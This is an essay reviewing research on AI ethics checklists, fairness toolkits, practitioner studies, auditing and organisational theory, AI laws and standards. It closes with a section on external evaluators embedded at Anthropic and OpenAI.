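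Hollanek argues in *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* that most toolkits oversimplify ethics, but is more hopeful about some unusual ones. Their makers draw on feminist theory, on posthumanism, which questions putting humans at the centre of everything, or on critical design, which uses objects to provoke questions. They insist that ethics is inseparable from politics and cannot become a box-ticking exercise for engineers. Hollanek does not reject company guidelines, and suggests drawing on both kinds of toolkit without overselling either. The advice is sensible, since feminist toolkits can also go unused.

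Cards can do some of what Wong and colleagues found missing from the toolkits. In *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023) tested an online deck for people in the technology industry. They found that taking turns reduced power gaps between participants, who also identified concrete ways to improve their work. A turn-taking rule may help a junior employee share local knowledge, even though the rule itself contains none.

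### Whether the pattern still holds

More recent reviews show much the same imbalance. In 2025 Kuehnert and colleagues identified 82 tested tools, counting a made-up case study as a test. Of these, 78.0% addressed the responsibilities of developers, 18.3% those of an organisation's leaders and 11.0% the role of end users. Only eight (9.8%) addressed the communities that a system affects.

Many of the tools for affected communities are useful only once a system is running, when it may already have done harm. One browser extension, for example, shows people who might be targeting them with political advertisements. Microsoft's Community Jury was the only tested tool that gave affected communities a part in deciding whether a system was worth building. The true imbalance may be somewhat smaller, because Kuehnert and colleagues searched academic databases, where activists seldom publish, and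 excluded tools meant for governments.

Deng and colleagues found some progress in their 2026 review, which covers studies of practitioners up to August 2025. Since 2023, companies have more often asked end users to test their systems and look for failures. But they usually do so after settling the main features, and often hear from users only through researchers or customer support staff. The tools still focus on a model's outputs and offer less help with earlier choices, such as what problem to solve. Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of development, and the researchers designed many of these with practitioners.

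Wong and colleagues finished their search 17 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not have found the gap that the spread of generative AI has since created. A typical fairness function needs a 1 or a 0, so it cannot handle a chatbot's reply to a tenant who asks about an eviction notice. It may also be hard to tell which groups the reply affects. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed struggled to define a fair output for such systems. They wanted to evaluate whole conversations, for instance for emotional manipulation, but standard fairness software mostly lacks ways to do this.

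Many companies now build products on models that another company trained. Their teams often cannot see the training data, so even with enough time and goodwill, they could not honestly answer a checklist's questions about how it was collected.

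## Fitting a general checklist to a particular product

Some of the details a team needs are easier to get than another company's training data, because someone in the company, or someone it could call, knows them. The critics' third premise is that users often cannot supply the missing local knowledge themselves. Researchers have tested this by asking practitioners how they adapt checklists and toolkits and, much less often, by watching them try.

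### Articulation work

Suppose a hospital team wants to answer question D.2 of the Deon checklist, on fairness across affected groups. Comparing the model's error rates by patients' language might take a data scientist an afternoon. But first somebody has to hear from the nurse that language matters, find out which department records it, get the privacy officer's permission to use it, and persuade the product manager to move a deadline. Afterwards somebody has to explain the results to the doctors and decide whether those results are good enough.

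Everything here except the comparison itself is articulation work, which is the planning, negotiating and adjusting that makes a formal procedure work in a real setting. The sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea in articles such as *The Articulation of Project Work* (1988). He thought such work continues throughout a project because circumstances keep changing. Lucy Suchman, who studied the photocopier users at Xerox, argued that the people who adopt an artifact have to keep designing it to suit their setting.

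Articulation work is easy to overlook because few project plans list persuading the privacy officer as a task. Star and Strauss (1999) discuss it in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* as part of a wider analysis of how work becomes invisible.

Some conditions make it harder to fit a checklist to a product. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) uses an account that Joan Fujimura developed while studying cancer research, in which spare resources and a clear division of labour reduce the articulation work a project needs, and uncertainty increases it. Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fairness. The interviewees engaged with social questions, but writing proposals, obtaining data and meeting deadlines limited how far they could go. A product team with a fixed launch date and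 nobody in charge of fairness is in a similar position.

### What practitioners wanted in 2020

Madaio and colleagues began their 2020 study with 14 interviews, partly to learn how technology companies were already dealing with fairness. Most of this work was ad hoc. An engineer would mention something odd to whoever sat nearby, or two colleagues would start talking in a hallway. Any follow-up depended on individuals who cared and were willing to be a nuisance. One participant, whose company had no set point for raising concerns, described being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior employees tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers.

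Many participants wanted more formality, since they had little local practice for a checklist to displace. One said that even when everyone in the room cared about fairness, the first tasks dropped under time pressure were "the ones that aren't official processes". Several compared a checklist to the "big red button" in software security and hoped it would let anyone raise a problem without becoming known as a troublemaker.

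Participants also wanted the checklist to fit the way their teams already worked, so the researchers tied each stage to moments when teams already paused. Two kinds of item fitted badly. Most participants thought it would be difficult to consult a wide range of outsiders because they lacked the money or the methods. Monitoring fairness after launch was also a problem, even for teams that already monitored revenue and speed. The researchers kept both kinds of item in the hope of pushing companies to change, and they added a prompt to consult outsiders at every stage.

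Participants expected to adapt the checklist. Their teams had already adapted general policies on privacy and accessibility, usually under a product manager, and one participant accepted that "teams do have to figure a certain amount out for themselves". But some participants from start-ups had no formal process for any part of software development, so they had no workflow to fit the checklist into.

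Much of this was prediction. In the second round of workshops, the researchers asked people what they thought of storyboards showing how a company might use the checklist, for example by having a product manager tailor it and share it with a team.

### Thirteen people adapt the checklist

For their 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. The participants described a recent project, edited the checklist to suit their work while thinking aloud, and drew a storyboard of how the editing had happened or would happen in their team. Three had used this checklist before and one had used Deon. Two had used checklists for sales or system design, and the other seven had not used any.

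The participant who had used Deon managed data scientists at a consultancy and worked on health projects. This manager's team starts with the off-the-shelf list and adds concerns from the health field, such as not sharing patient information protected by HIPAA, the American law on health records. They do this during the half-day meeting that opens a project or in a separate meeting. Other participants wanted to change the structure. One asked whether a team could skip irrelevant stages. Another wanted to break up the six stages and regroup the items by theme, because the same theme might come up at several points in a project.

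Each change created work for someone. Participants mostly expected product managers to decide which items applied, with help from data scientists. Far fewer mentioned experts from outside the team, although one participant who worked on a health system wanted to hear from clinicians, nurses and the person who does the billing. Some participants did not feel able or free to make large changes.

The checklist also has to fit into the company's other procedures. A policy adviser suggested adding fairness questions to the existing privacy review, because colleagues were already tired of reviews. That would avoid an extra meeting, but a privacy reviewer might then treat fairness as part of privacy. Other participants wanted the items in their project-management software. Such software suits tasks that a team finishes once, but a team may need to return to a fairness question whenever the product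 changes. Some companies' in-house tools had no easy way to add a checklist, so teams had to find workarounds.

Turning a question into a task was harder still. The policy adviser loved an item about who gains or loses power through the system, but expected the colleague who received it to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" At a bank, a useful task might be to find out how many rejected applicants appeal and who reviews the appeals, but someone would need to know how the bank handles appeals to think of it.

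The work also had benefits. The consultancy manager's team discusses early in a project whether its model should include race or gender. If someone later asks why race is in the data, a colleague can refer to that discussion, when the team agreed that it needed the data to measure the model's effect on each group. The manager called this shorthand one of the most valuable parts of the process. A cloud architect thought that people who had filled in a template a few times would stay aware of the issues without it.

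If they are right, some of the benefit comes from adapting the checklist, and a team given a perfectly tailored one would have less reason to hold the discussion. This complicates the third premise, which treats contextualisation purely as a burden. The evidence is slight, though, since the best example comes from one manager who was describing a different checklist.

Nearly all participants described some tension over ownership. The cloud architect called creating a template "a gray zone" with no clear owner, so nobody improved the template. A product manager who had used the Microsoft checklist wanted a trained adviser to read the team's answers, point out what it had missed and, if necessary, recommend against going ahead. The manager did not know who had the authority to make the final decision. The consultancy manager feared that a compliance officer who imposed the checklist on every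 project would turn it into busywork, and thought data scientists should use it to force a conversation with decision-makers.

Better wording would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have power over a product. It also would not help at the client companies the cloud architect described, where executives worried about responsible AI, middle managers wanted the best performance figures, and many younger data scientists wanted to top a leaderboard.

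The researchers recruited participants through their contacts and through other participants, and most of those interviewed worked for large technology companies. They were probably more interested in fairness than the average engineer. If even they doubted that they had the skill or authority to adapt a checklist, the problem is likely to be worse elsewhere. But 13 interviews cannot show how often teams adapt checklists successfully, and these interviews suggest that a team with time, a willing manager and some knowledge of its field can restore much of what a general checklist leaves out.

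### A template adapted for the wrong dataset

Adapting a document can also remove something its next user will need. In their 2024 paper, Madaio and colleagues retell a case from Pushkarna and colleagues' research on Data Cards, which are structured summaries of datasets. A team used a Data Card template for one dataset, then modified it for a second dataset they believed to be similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again. Madaio and colleagues compare such mistakes to the portability trap described by Selbst and colleagues.

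Suppose the first dataset contained photographs of shoes, and the team deleted the section on whether the people pictured had agreed to appear. If the second dataset contained photographs of customers wearing the shoes, the team would need that section, but nothing in its version of the form would remind anyone of it. If the team had left the section blank instead, people using the form could at least see that someone had once thought the question worth asking.

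A team's local version becomes a general artifact as soon as the team uses it for something else. It may be a worse one than the original, whose makers tried to allow for many kinds of data. Going back to the full template for each new dataset would avoid this, as would keeping the deleted headings with a line on why they did not apply. Both options make the form longer, and people presumably delete sections to shorten it.

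### Fairness software in the hands of beginners

Someone who has not adapted a checklist may get stuck on a question. Fairness software will usually return a number anyway.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners try fairness toolkits for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. Before the interview, the participants used records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools to build a model that would help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and used one of them to look for unfairness in their model and reduce it, explaining their thoughts aloud.

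Nine participants assumed that students' sex was sensitive information. Seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring columns such as sex or address. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and it often fails because other columns carry the same information. None of the seven considered that a model without access to a student's sex may still infer it from, say, the student's choice of subjects.

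The software also affected which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Both toolkits offered better support for sorting cases into categories, such as pass and fail, and five of the seven switched to predicting categories. Suppose the pass mark is 10 out of 20. A model that predicts only pass or fail puts a student heading for a 9 with one heading for a 3, so a school with few tutoring places cannot tell which of them needs help more. Changing the problem to suit the tool troubled only two participants.

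Most participants then copied code straight from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to work out what choosing a particular fairness metric or sensitive column might imply. But many recognised the gaps in their knowledge, and several wanted to ask education experts or the people who had collected the data. A participant in Sweden, where datasets seldom record race, wanted expert advice before deciding which columns might introduce bias.

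The set-up explains some of this. Participants had an hour with unfamiliar software and data from a school system that few of them can have known, whereas a team working on its own product can ask colleagues. But participants said they would look for shortcuts at work too. Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners for the 2022 study, and 14 of the 24 who answered the survey's last question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

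According to Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of research on practitioners, Balayn and colleagues found a worse kind of misuse in 2023. Many people ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it was appropriate, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked.

A lending example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a bank's model approves 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, so the ratio of approval rates is a perfect 1.0. The first group includes 60 people who would repay, and the model approves 45 of them. The second group includes 40 such people, and the model approves 38. The model has turned down 25% of the people who would repay in the first group and 5% in the second. A team could call the model fair if it reported only the ratio, but would have to call it unfair if it reported only these refusals.

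AI Fairness 360 had more than 70 metrics at the time of the 2022 study, so a team that runs them all will probably find some that make its product look good. To choose well, the team has to know which of its product's mistakes hurt people most. Some users don't know this (the third premise), and others may know it but still prefer a metric with a flattering result.

### How far 161 studies can be trusted

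The 2026 review of 161 studies finds that the growth in use and customisation reported by Deng and colleagues extends to technical tools. Some practitioners adjust software that explains a model's decisions so that it highlights the features most relevant to their customers. But more than 100 of the papers include complaints that the available tools are too abstract, compared with 19 proposals for tailored ones. More than 120 papers found that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, often lack the expertise or training to do the work well.

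Large companies' guidelines also seem hard for other organisations to apply. The review cites a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to use guidelines from the big technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to specific stages of development.

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people about their work while they do it, and two ran controlled experiments. People forget what they did, or describe what they think they should have done. People who volunteer to talk about responsible AI probably also care more about it than their colleagues do. This could exaggerate how much adapting goes on. It could also exaggerate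 the obstacles, since people who care about something tend to notice what gets in the way.

The review exaggerates what Madaio and colleagues found in their 2024 checklist study. It says the study observed data scientists and product managers who "actively customized checklist items" and integrated them into existing workflows, and it treats this as a notable shift since 2020. But Madaio and colleagues had asked the participants to customise the checklist during the interview, and most had never used it. The study called its method a "retrospective contextual inquiry", though it consisted of interviews.

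Even so, the growth in use is probably real, since many separate studies report it. One study in the review, by Vaast, avoids the problem of comparing different people at different times by returning in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. They thought that AI ethics had come to matter more, though this is still a finding about opinions. Only two of the 161 studies are controlled experiments, so there is little evidence on whether a tailored tool leads to a better product than a general one.

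### Designs that leave room for judgement

Some designers try to get people to look for the missing knowledge rather than supplying it themselves. Katie Shilton, who studies values in technology design, introduced the term "values levers" for practices that prompt discussion of ethics. In fieldwork at a university laboratory developing ways to collect personal data with mobile phones, she found that some ordinary activities had this effect. For example, testing a prototype on themselves led engineers to talk about privacy and design for it.

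Madaio and colleagues wanted their checklist to work in a similar way. They used words like "scrutinize" in its items and asked teams to define their own fairness criteria rather than meet a fixed threshold. Nobody can complete such an item by copying an answer from another product. But a busy engineer, like the policy adviser's imagined colleague, may not know where to begin.

In the 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues recommend "positive ambiguity", an idea from research on privacy law. When a law is broad, companies have to work out what it requires, which can give the employees who interpret it a larger role. The researchers also ask how far a team can adapt a resource before it no longer reflects its designers' values. This matters because fixed wording makes it harder for teams to drop questions they would rather not answer. A team that is free to tailor the Microsoft checklist can delete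 the line about whether the system should exist at all.

Another approach is to write the tool with the people who will use it. One of the 19 tailored proposals that Deng and colleagues found is Farsight, which Wang and colleagues designed with ten practitioners. It helps people identify possible harms while building early versions of products based on language models. Bogucka and colleagues developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, and it won praise for matching the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and being practical to use within existing development processes. Co-design of this kind adds knowledge of how companies work, but less knowledge of the people a product affects unless they take part too. Few of the proposals so far are for a particular field or application.

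All these designs need people who are willing to use them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who were unwilling. In 2023 they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had put a great deal of effort into templates, training and coaching. They saw data scientists mostly ignore these resources. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the part on data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another, asked about possible concerns, replied at once that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

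The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender had led people to think that other kinds of product were safe. So they built a program that uses a language model to write short stories about harm that a practitioner's own system could cause. The practitioner describes the product, and the program lists people the product could affect, including some a team might easily forget. It combines these people with different types of harm to write the stories, then rewrites predictable ones to make them more surprising, adds concrete detail, and picks the two with the most serious consequences. In one story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

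They tested these "sticky stories" on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already committed to responsible AI. Each worked through two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own. Everyone did the first section without help. For the second, some saw two sticky stories and others saw two ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a single prompt.

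| Stories shown with the second section | Average minutes on the first section | Average minutes on the second section | New categories of harm identified in the second section, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

The stories always came second, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change within each group. These are less likely to explain the difference between the groups, since both did the sections without stories first. The extra time spent is weak evidence on its own, because people also slow down when they are confused. The new categories of harm are better evidence that the stories made people think, although the count includes unlikely harms. In a separate test, an AI model rated 89% of the sticky stories relevant, against 98% of the ordinary ones, and Nahar and colleagues admit that some were overly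 dramatic.

Some of the changes of mind were substantial. One participant, who worked on software that writes code, first said its potential to harm society was very low, but after reading the stories accepted that such a tool could work less well on code from projects that do not use English. It is unclear whether such effects last. The researchers wrote to 25 participants after two months, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection, while the other three reported little or no concrete change. Nobody checked whether the reported changes had happened, and people who had done nothing may have been less likely to reply.

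Toolkit makers usually leave users to adapt a toolkit to their own context. The program does some of this for them by turning a general list of harms into an example about one product. But it has only the practitioner's description and what the language model has learned from other text. It might suggest to the hospital team that patients who speak little of the local language could get worse results, but a team that had never spoken to the nurse would still have to ask to find out that these patients' records are incomplete.

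## Who reads the completed checklist

A team that has completed a checklist usually has to show it to someone. The critics' fourth premise is that organisations come to treat the completed artifact as the ethical work itself. Whether they do depends a good deal on who reads it and what that person can decide.

Suppose a bank's data scientists write "yes" under question D.2 of the Deon checklist, on fairness across affected groups. Their manager wants to know whether the launch can go ahead. The bank's lawyer knows the answer could become evidence in a lawsuit, and may prefer that nobody record how much the results differed between groups. An auditor looks for a signature and a date. A regulator may want to compare the bank with its competitors. Most of these people can do their jobs without knowing which groups the team compared, and the loan applicants, who have the most at stake, never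 see the file.

Published forms can contain just as little detail. The G7 countries set up a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima process, under which AI developers answer a standard questionnaire. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. Its next answer gives more detail, listing some of its measures, such as how often it flags an output. A reader can count how many companies answered "yes", but can't learn from that answer whether an incident report ever changed a product.

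### Procedures on paper

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations that do different work have such similar departments and procedures. They argued that organisations adopt many of these because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety office finds it easier to win customers and official approval, whether or not the office makes anyone safer.

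Procedures that satisfy outsiders often fit the work badly. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting what their members do differ from their formal procedures. They keep the procedure, leave staff to work much as they think best, and avoid looking too closely at results. They also set goals they can be sure of meeting. Hospitals, in their example, "treat, not cure, patients", and a company does much the same when it announces how many ethics reviews it has completed.

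Decoupling the form from practice can hide good work as well as bad. If a hospital introduced a form that was poorly suited to its product, a conscientious team might fill it in quickly and carry on with the useful work elsewhere.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can also follow its procedures faithfully without getting any closer to their purpose. The bank might compare error rates for men and women every quarter, file each result, and never notice that its model turns down reliable borrowers who have recently immigrated. This failure is harder to detect than a team ticking "yes" without running a test, because everyone has done what the procedure requires.

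### Checking the controls

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot inspect everything a large organisation does, so they practise what Power called the control of control. They check the organisation's own systems of control, for example whether managers have assigned responsibilities and kept records.

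Suppose a bank has 400 models and requires a fairness review for each. An auditor picks 20 at random, finds 20 signed reviews, and reports that the control works. This is quite a good test of whether the reviews exist, because if 40 of the 400 models had none, a sample of 20 would miss all of them only 11.5% of the time. But the auditor has not checked whether any of the models rejects reliable borrowers.

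Checking controls makes sense where a control largely determines the result. A hospital that locks its medicine cupboard and logs every key will lose few drugs, so an auditor who checks the lock and the log has evidence that theft is rare. A signed fairness review is much weaker evidence that a model is fair.

Power thought audits could fail in two ways. An organisation may decouple them from its work, so that a few specialists satisfy the auditors and nobody else notices. Or the audit may "colonise" the organisation, so that people come to define good work as work an auditor can verify. An ethics team might, for example, drop long interviews with rejected applicants and run more statistical tests, because tests leave a tidier record. This is close to Scott's claim that a simplification remakes what it describes. Power supported his argument with mostly British examples and did not measure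 how often either failure happens.

### Ethics owners and ethics entrepreneurs

The staff who run ethics procedures have to make them acceptable to the rest of the company. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf and colleagues drew on interviews and other fieldwork with these "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, and found them caught between outside critics and three common industry beliefs: that talented engineers can work out ethical questions themselves, that most problems have a technical solution, and that ethics must not cost more than the market will bear. Someone in that position has good reason to offer colleagues a checklist, which looks like their other tools and takes little time.

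Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people about ethics work in technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they were trying to establish new practices, often with little authority. Policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled from one another, and the workers faced three main obstacles:

- Product teams organised their work around launches, and ethics could delay a launch.
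- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and it is hard to put a number on harm that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on.

It may take an ethics worker a year to learn which manager will listen, and that local knowledge loses most of its value when a reorganisation moves the manager. Ali and colleagues conclude that people who raised ethical problems took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. The study gives the ethics workers' side, and their managers might have described the same disputes differently.

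Deng and colleagues found two recent studies in which the quality of ethics documentation counted towards practitioners' performance targets, which motivated them to keep doing laborious work that earlier teams had neglected. But targets can also distort the work, as the French window tax led people to build houses with fewer windows. Neither the reported motivation nor practitioners' fear of box-ticking shows how the products were affected.

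### A form and a complaint

A standard document can persuade people who would ignore a colleague. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, explored this through 75 remote interviews between early 2021 and late 2023. The participants included researchers, company developers, open-source contributors and activists, and 57 were men. Widder had no fixed list of questions, but often asked what people enjoyed at work and what they saw as a chore.

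The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a system. This included ethics questionnaires and often model cards, which are short standard summaries of what a model is for and how well it works. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues had left them to her ever since.

Another engineer was unhappy that two people might fill in the same model card differently. His team was writing software to calculate the answers, and he had not decided whether the questions needed a person at all. But two people who answered differently might both have good reasons, and if software calculated the answers, they would have no occasion to discuss those reasons.

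Widder contrasts these documents with complaints based on a particular person's experience. A woman of colour working on virtual reality asked her team to let users change the colour of their virtual hands and to support users with one hand. She first cited research on how diversity brings customers back. Then she told colleagues that she had seen white hands in place of her own, though she feared they would dismiss this as a quirk of her identity. She was told that nobody had asked for such features, and the team made the hands grey.

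Widder argues that numbers and standard documents have won some respect for AI ethics, but that relying on them makes experience like hers seem less legitimate. He still praises measurement work such as Gender Shades, which documented how face recognition worked less well for some genders and skin types, and he calls for "humble technical practices" whose designers make clear what their methods cannot show.

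The virtual reality case supports only part of his argument. The engineer offered research, which her company was supposed to respect, as well as her own experience. The company put commercial demand above both, since "nobody" meant no paying customer. Widder also sought out some people whose employers had ignored their concerns, so his interviews cannot show how often such complaints succeed. And a standard form might have helped the engineer by requiring someone at the company to answer whether the product worked for people of every skin colour.

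### When a required form protects an employee

Suppose an engineer at the bank discovers on Thursday that the model rejects many more of the reliable borrowers in one group than in another, and the launch is on Monday. Without a required form, she has to object personally and hope her colleagues take it well. If the bank forbids any launch until she has signed an answer to D.2, she can decline to sign. Her manager can still overrule her, but has to do so on the record, where a regulator or court may later read the manager's decision as well as her work.

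This works only if the bank enforces the rule and the manager expects someone to read the record. A law can create both conditions. It can also make it easier to get funding for ethics work, since a director who turns down an ethics team's request for staff may find it harder to refuse the legal department.

The research supports the claim that law gets companies' attention. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to existing privacy law. European practitioners often traced their awareness of responsible AI to the European Union's data protection rules. It is less certain that this attention leads to good work. Deng and colleagues also review studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal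 requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

The type of law seems to matter. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries. In the United States and Germany, the officers tended to be influential and to take part in product decisions. In France and Spain, they had less influence and spent more time on formalities such as registering databases with the regulator. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute part of this difference to rules that left American and German companies more to work out for themselves.

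Evidence about results is rarer, but employment research provides some. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, used data on 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programmes preceded increases in the share of women and Black people in management. Training and evaluating managers had the least effect. The broadest gains followed when employers made a committee or a member of staff responsible for progress, and training and evaluations also worked better in those workplaces. The study was not an experiment, and promoting managers is different from testing software. Still, it suggests that a procedure achieves more when a particular person or committee is responsible for the outcome.

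A legally required disclosure may achieve very little if few people read it. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers can decide whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to cover it, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Job applicants, whom the law was meant to inform, can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

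### What laws and standards now ask for

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires a company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, to manage its risks through a documented process, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. For most high-risk uses, the supplier judges its own compliance, and outsiders read the full file only if the authorities ask for it.

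The Act also requires local knowledge in one provision. Before a bank uses a high-risk credit-scoring system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and describe which groups its own use of the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. A general product description would not provide these details, but the bank may provide them without speaking to anyone in those groups. It then sends a completed template to a public authority.

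These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards bodies therefore have great influence over what a regulator will later read. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

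Companies can already buy certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's management system for AI, including its policies, assignment of responsibilities, impact assessments and internal audits. A certificate helps customers check whether a supplier has a process for assessing harm. It does not certify that any particular product is fair, so it is a clear example of Power's control of control. It also does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

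The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Deng and colleagues found studies of companies building the framework into their own procedures. Widder objects that NIST lists key characteristics of trustworthy AI as if everyone understood them in the same way, even though it acknowledges that people disagree about what makes AI trustworthy.

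Even a voluntary framework can acquire legal force. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. This rewards companies for looking for problems, but it also gives their lawyers a strong interest in how company documents describe the search. The officials who decide what the framework contains may also have other aims. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove its references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

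### Assessors inside the company

Anyone who reads a company's documents depends on what its staff chose to write down. In late 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders see more than that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work and wanted to bring evaluators' understanding closer to its own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

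One reason for assessors to work on site is that they can observe situated practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model's dangers often come partly from how the company handles it, such as whether the company monitors every use. An assessor who receives only a finished model cannot see how staff respond when it misbehaves.

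Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Scott's terms, it is more like sending an official to live in the village instead of reading its land register. The official may learn that five families use a field registered to one owner. The terms of the visit determine what the official can then report to the capital.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of OpenAI's agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions from Apollo.

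| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and safety documents |
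| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto over publication | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | What it thinks of the redactions, without revealing their content | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

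Both companies' terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's did a year earlier. At that time, OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under the new agreement, Transluce controls its own report, subject to the restrictions in the table, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted copy.

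Access to people is more restricted at OpenAI. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce writes that the access in its own pilot is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

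Informal talk matters because problems often surface there first, as fairness concerns did in the 2020 checklist study by Madaio and colleagues. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may refuse to confirm a remark, but Apollo may then disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but employees may have doubts that no document records.

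Some evidence suggests that wider access changes what assessors learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions were documents, so what assessors could learn depended on which one they were allowed to read. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

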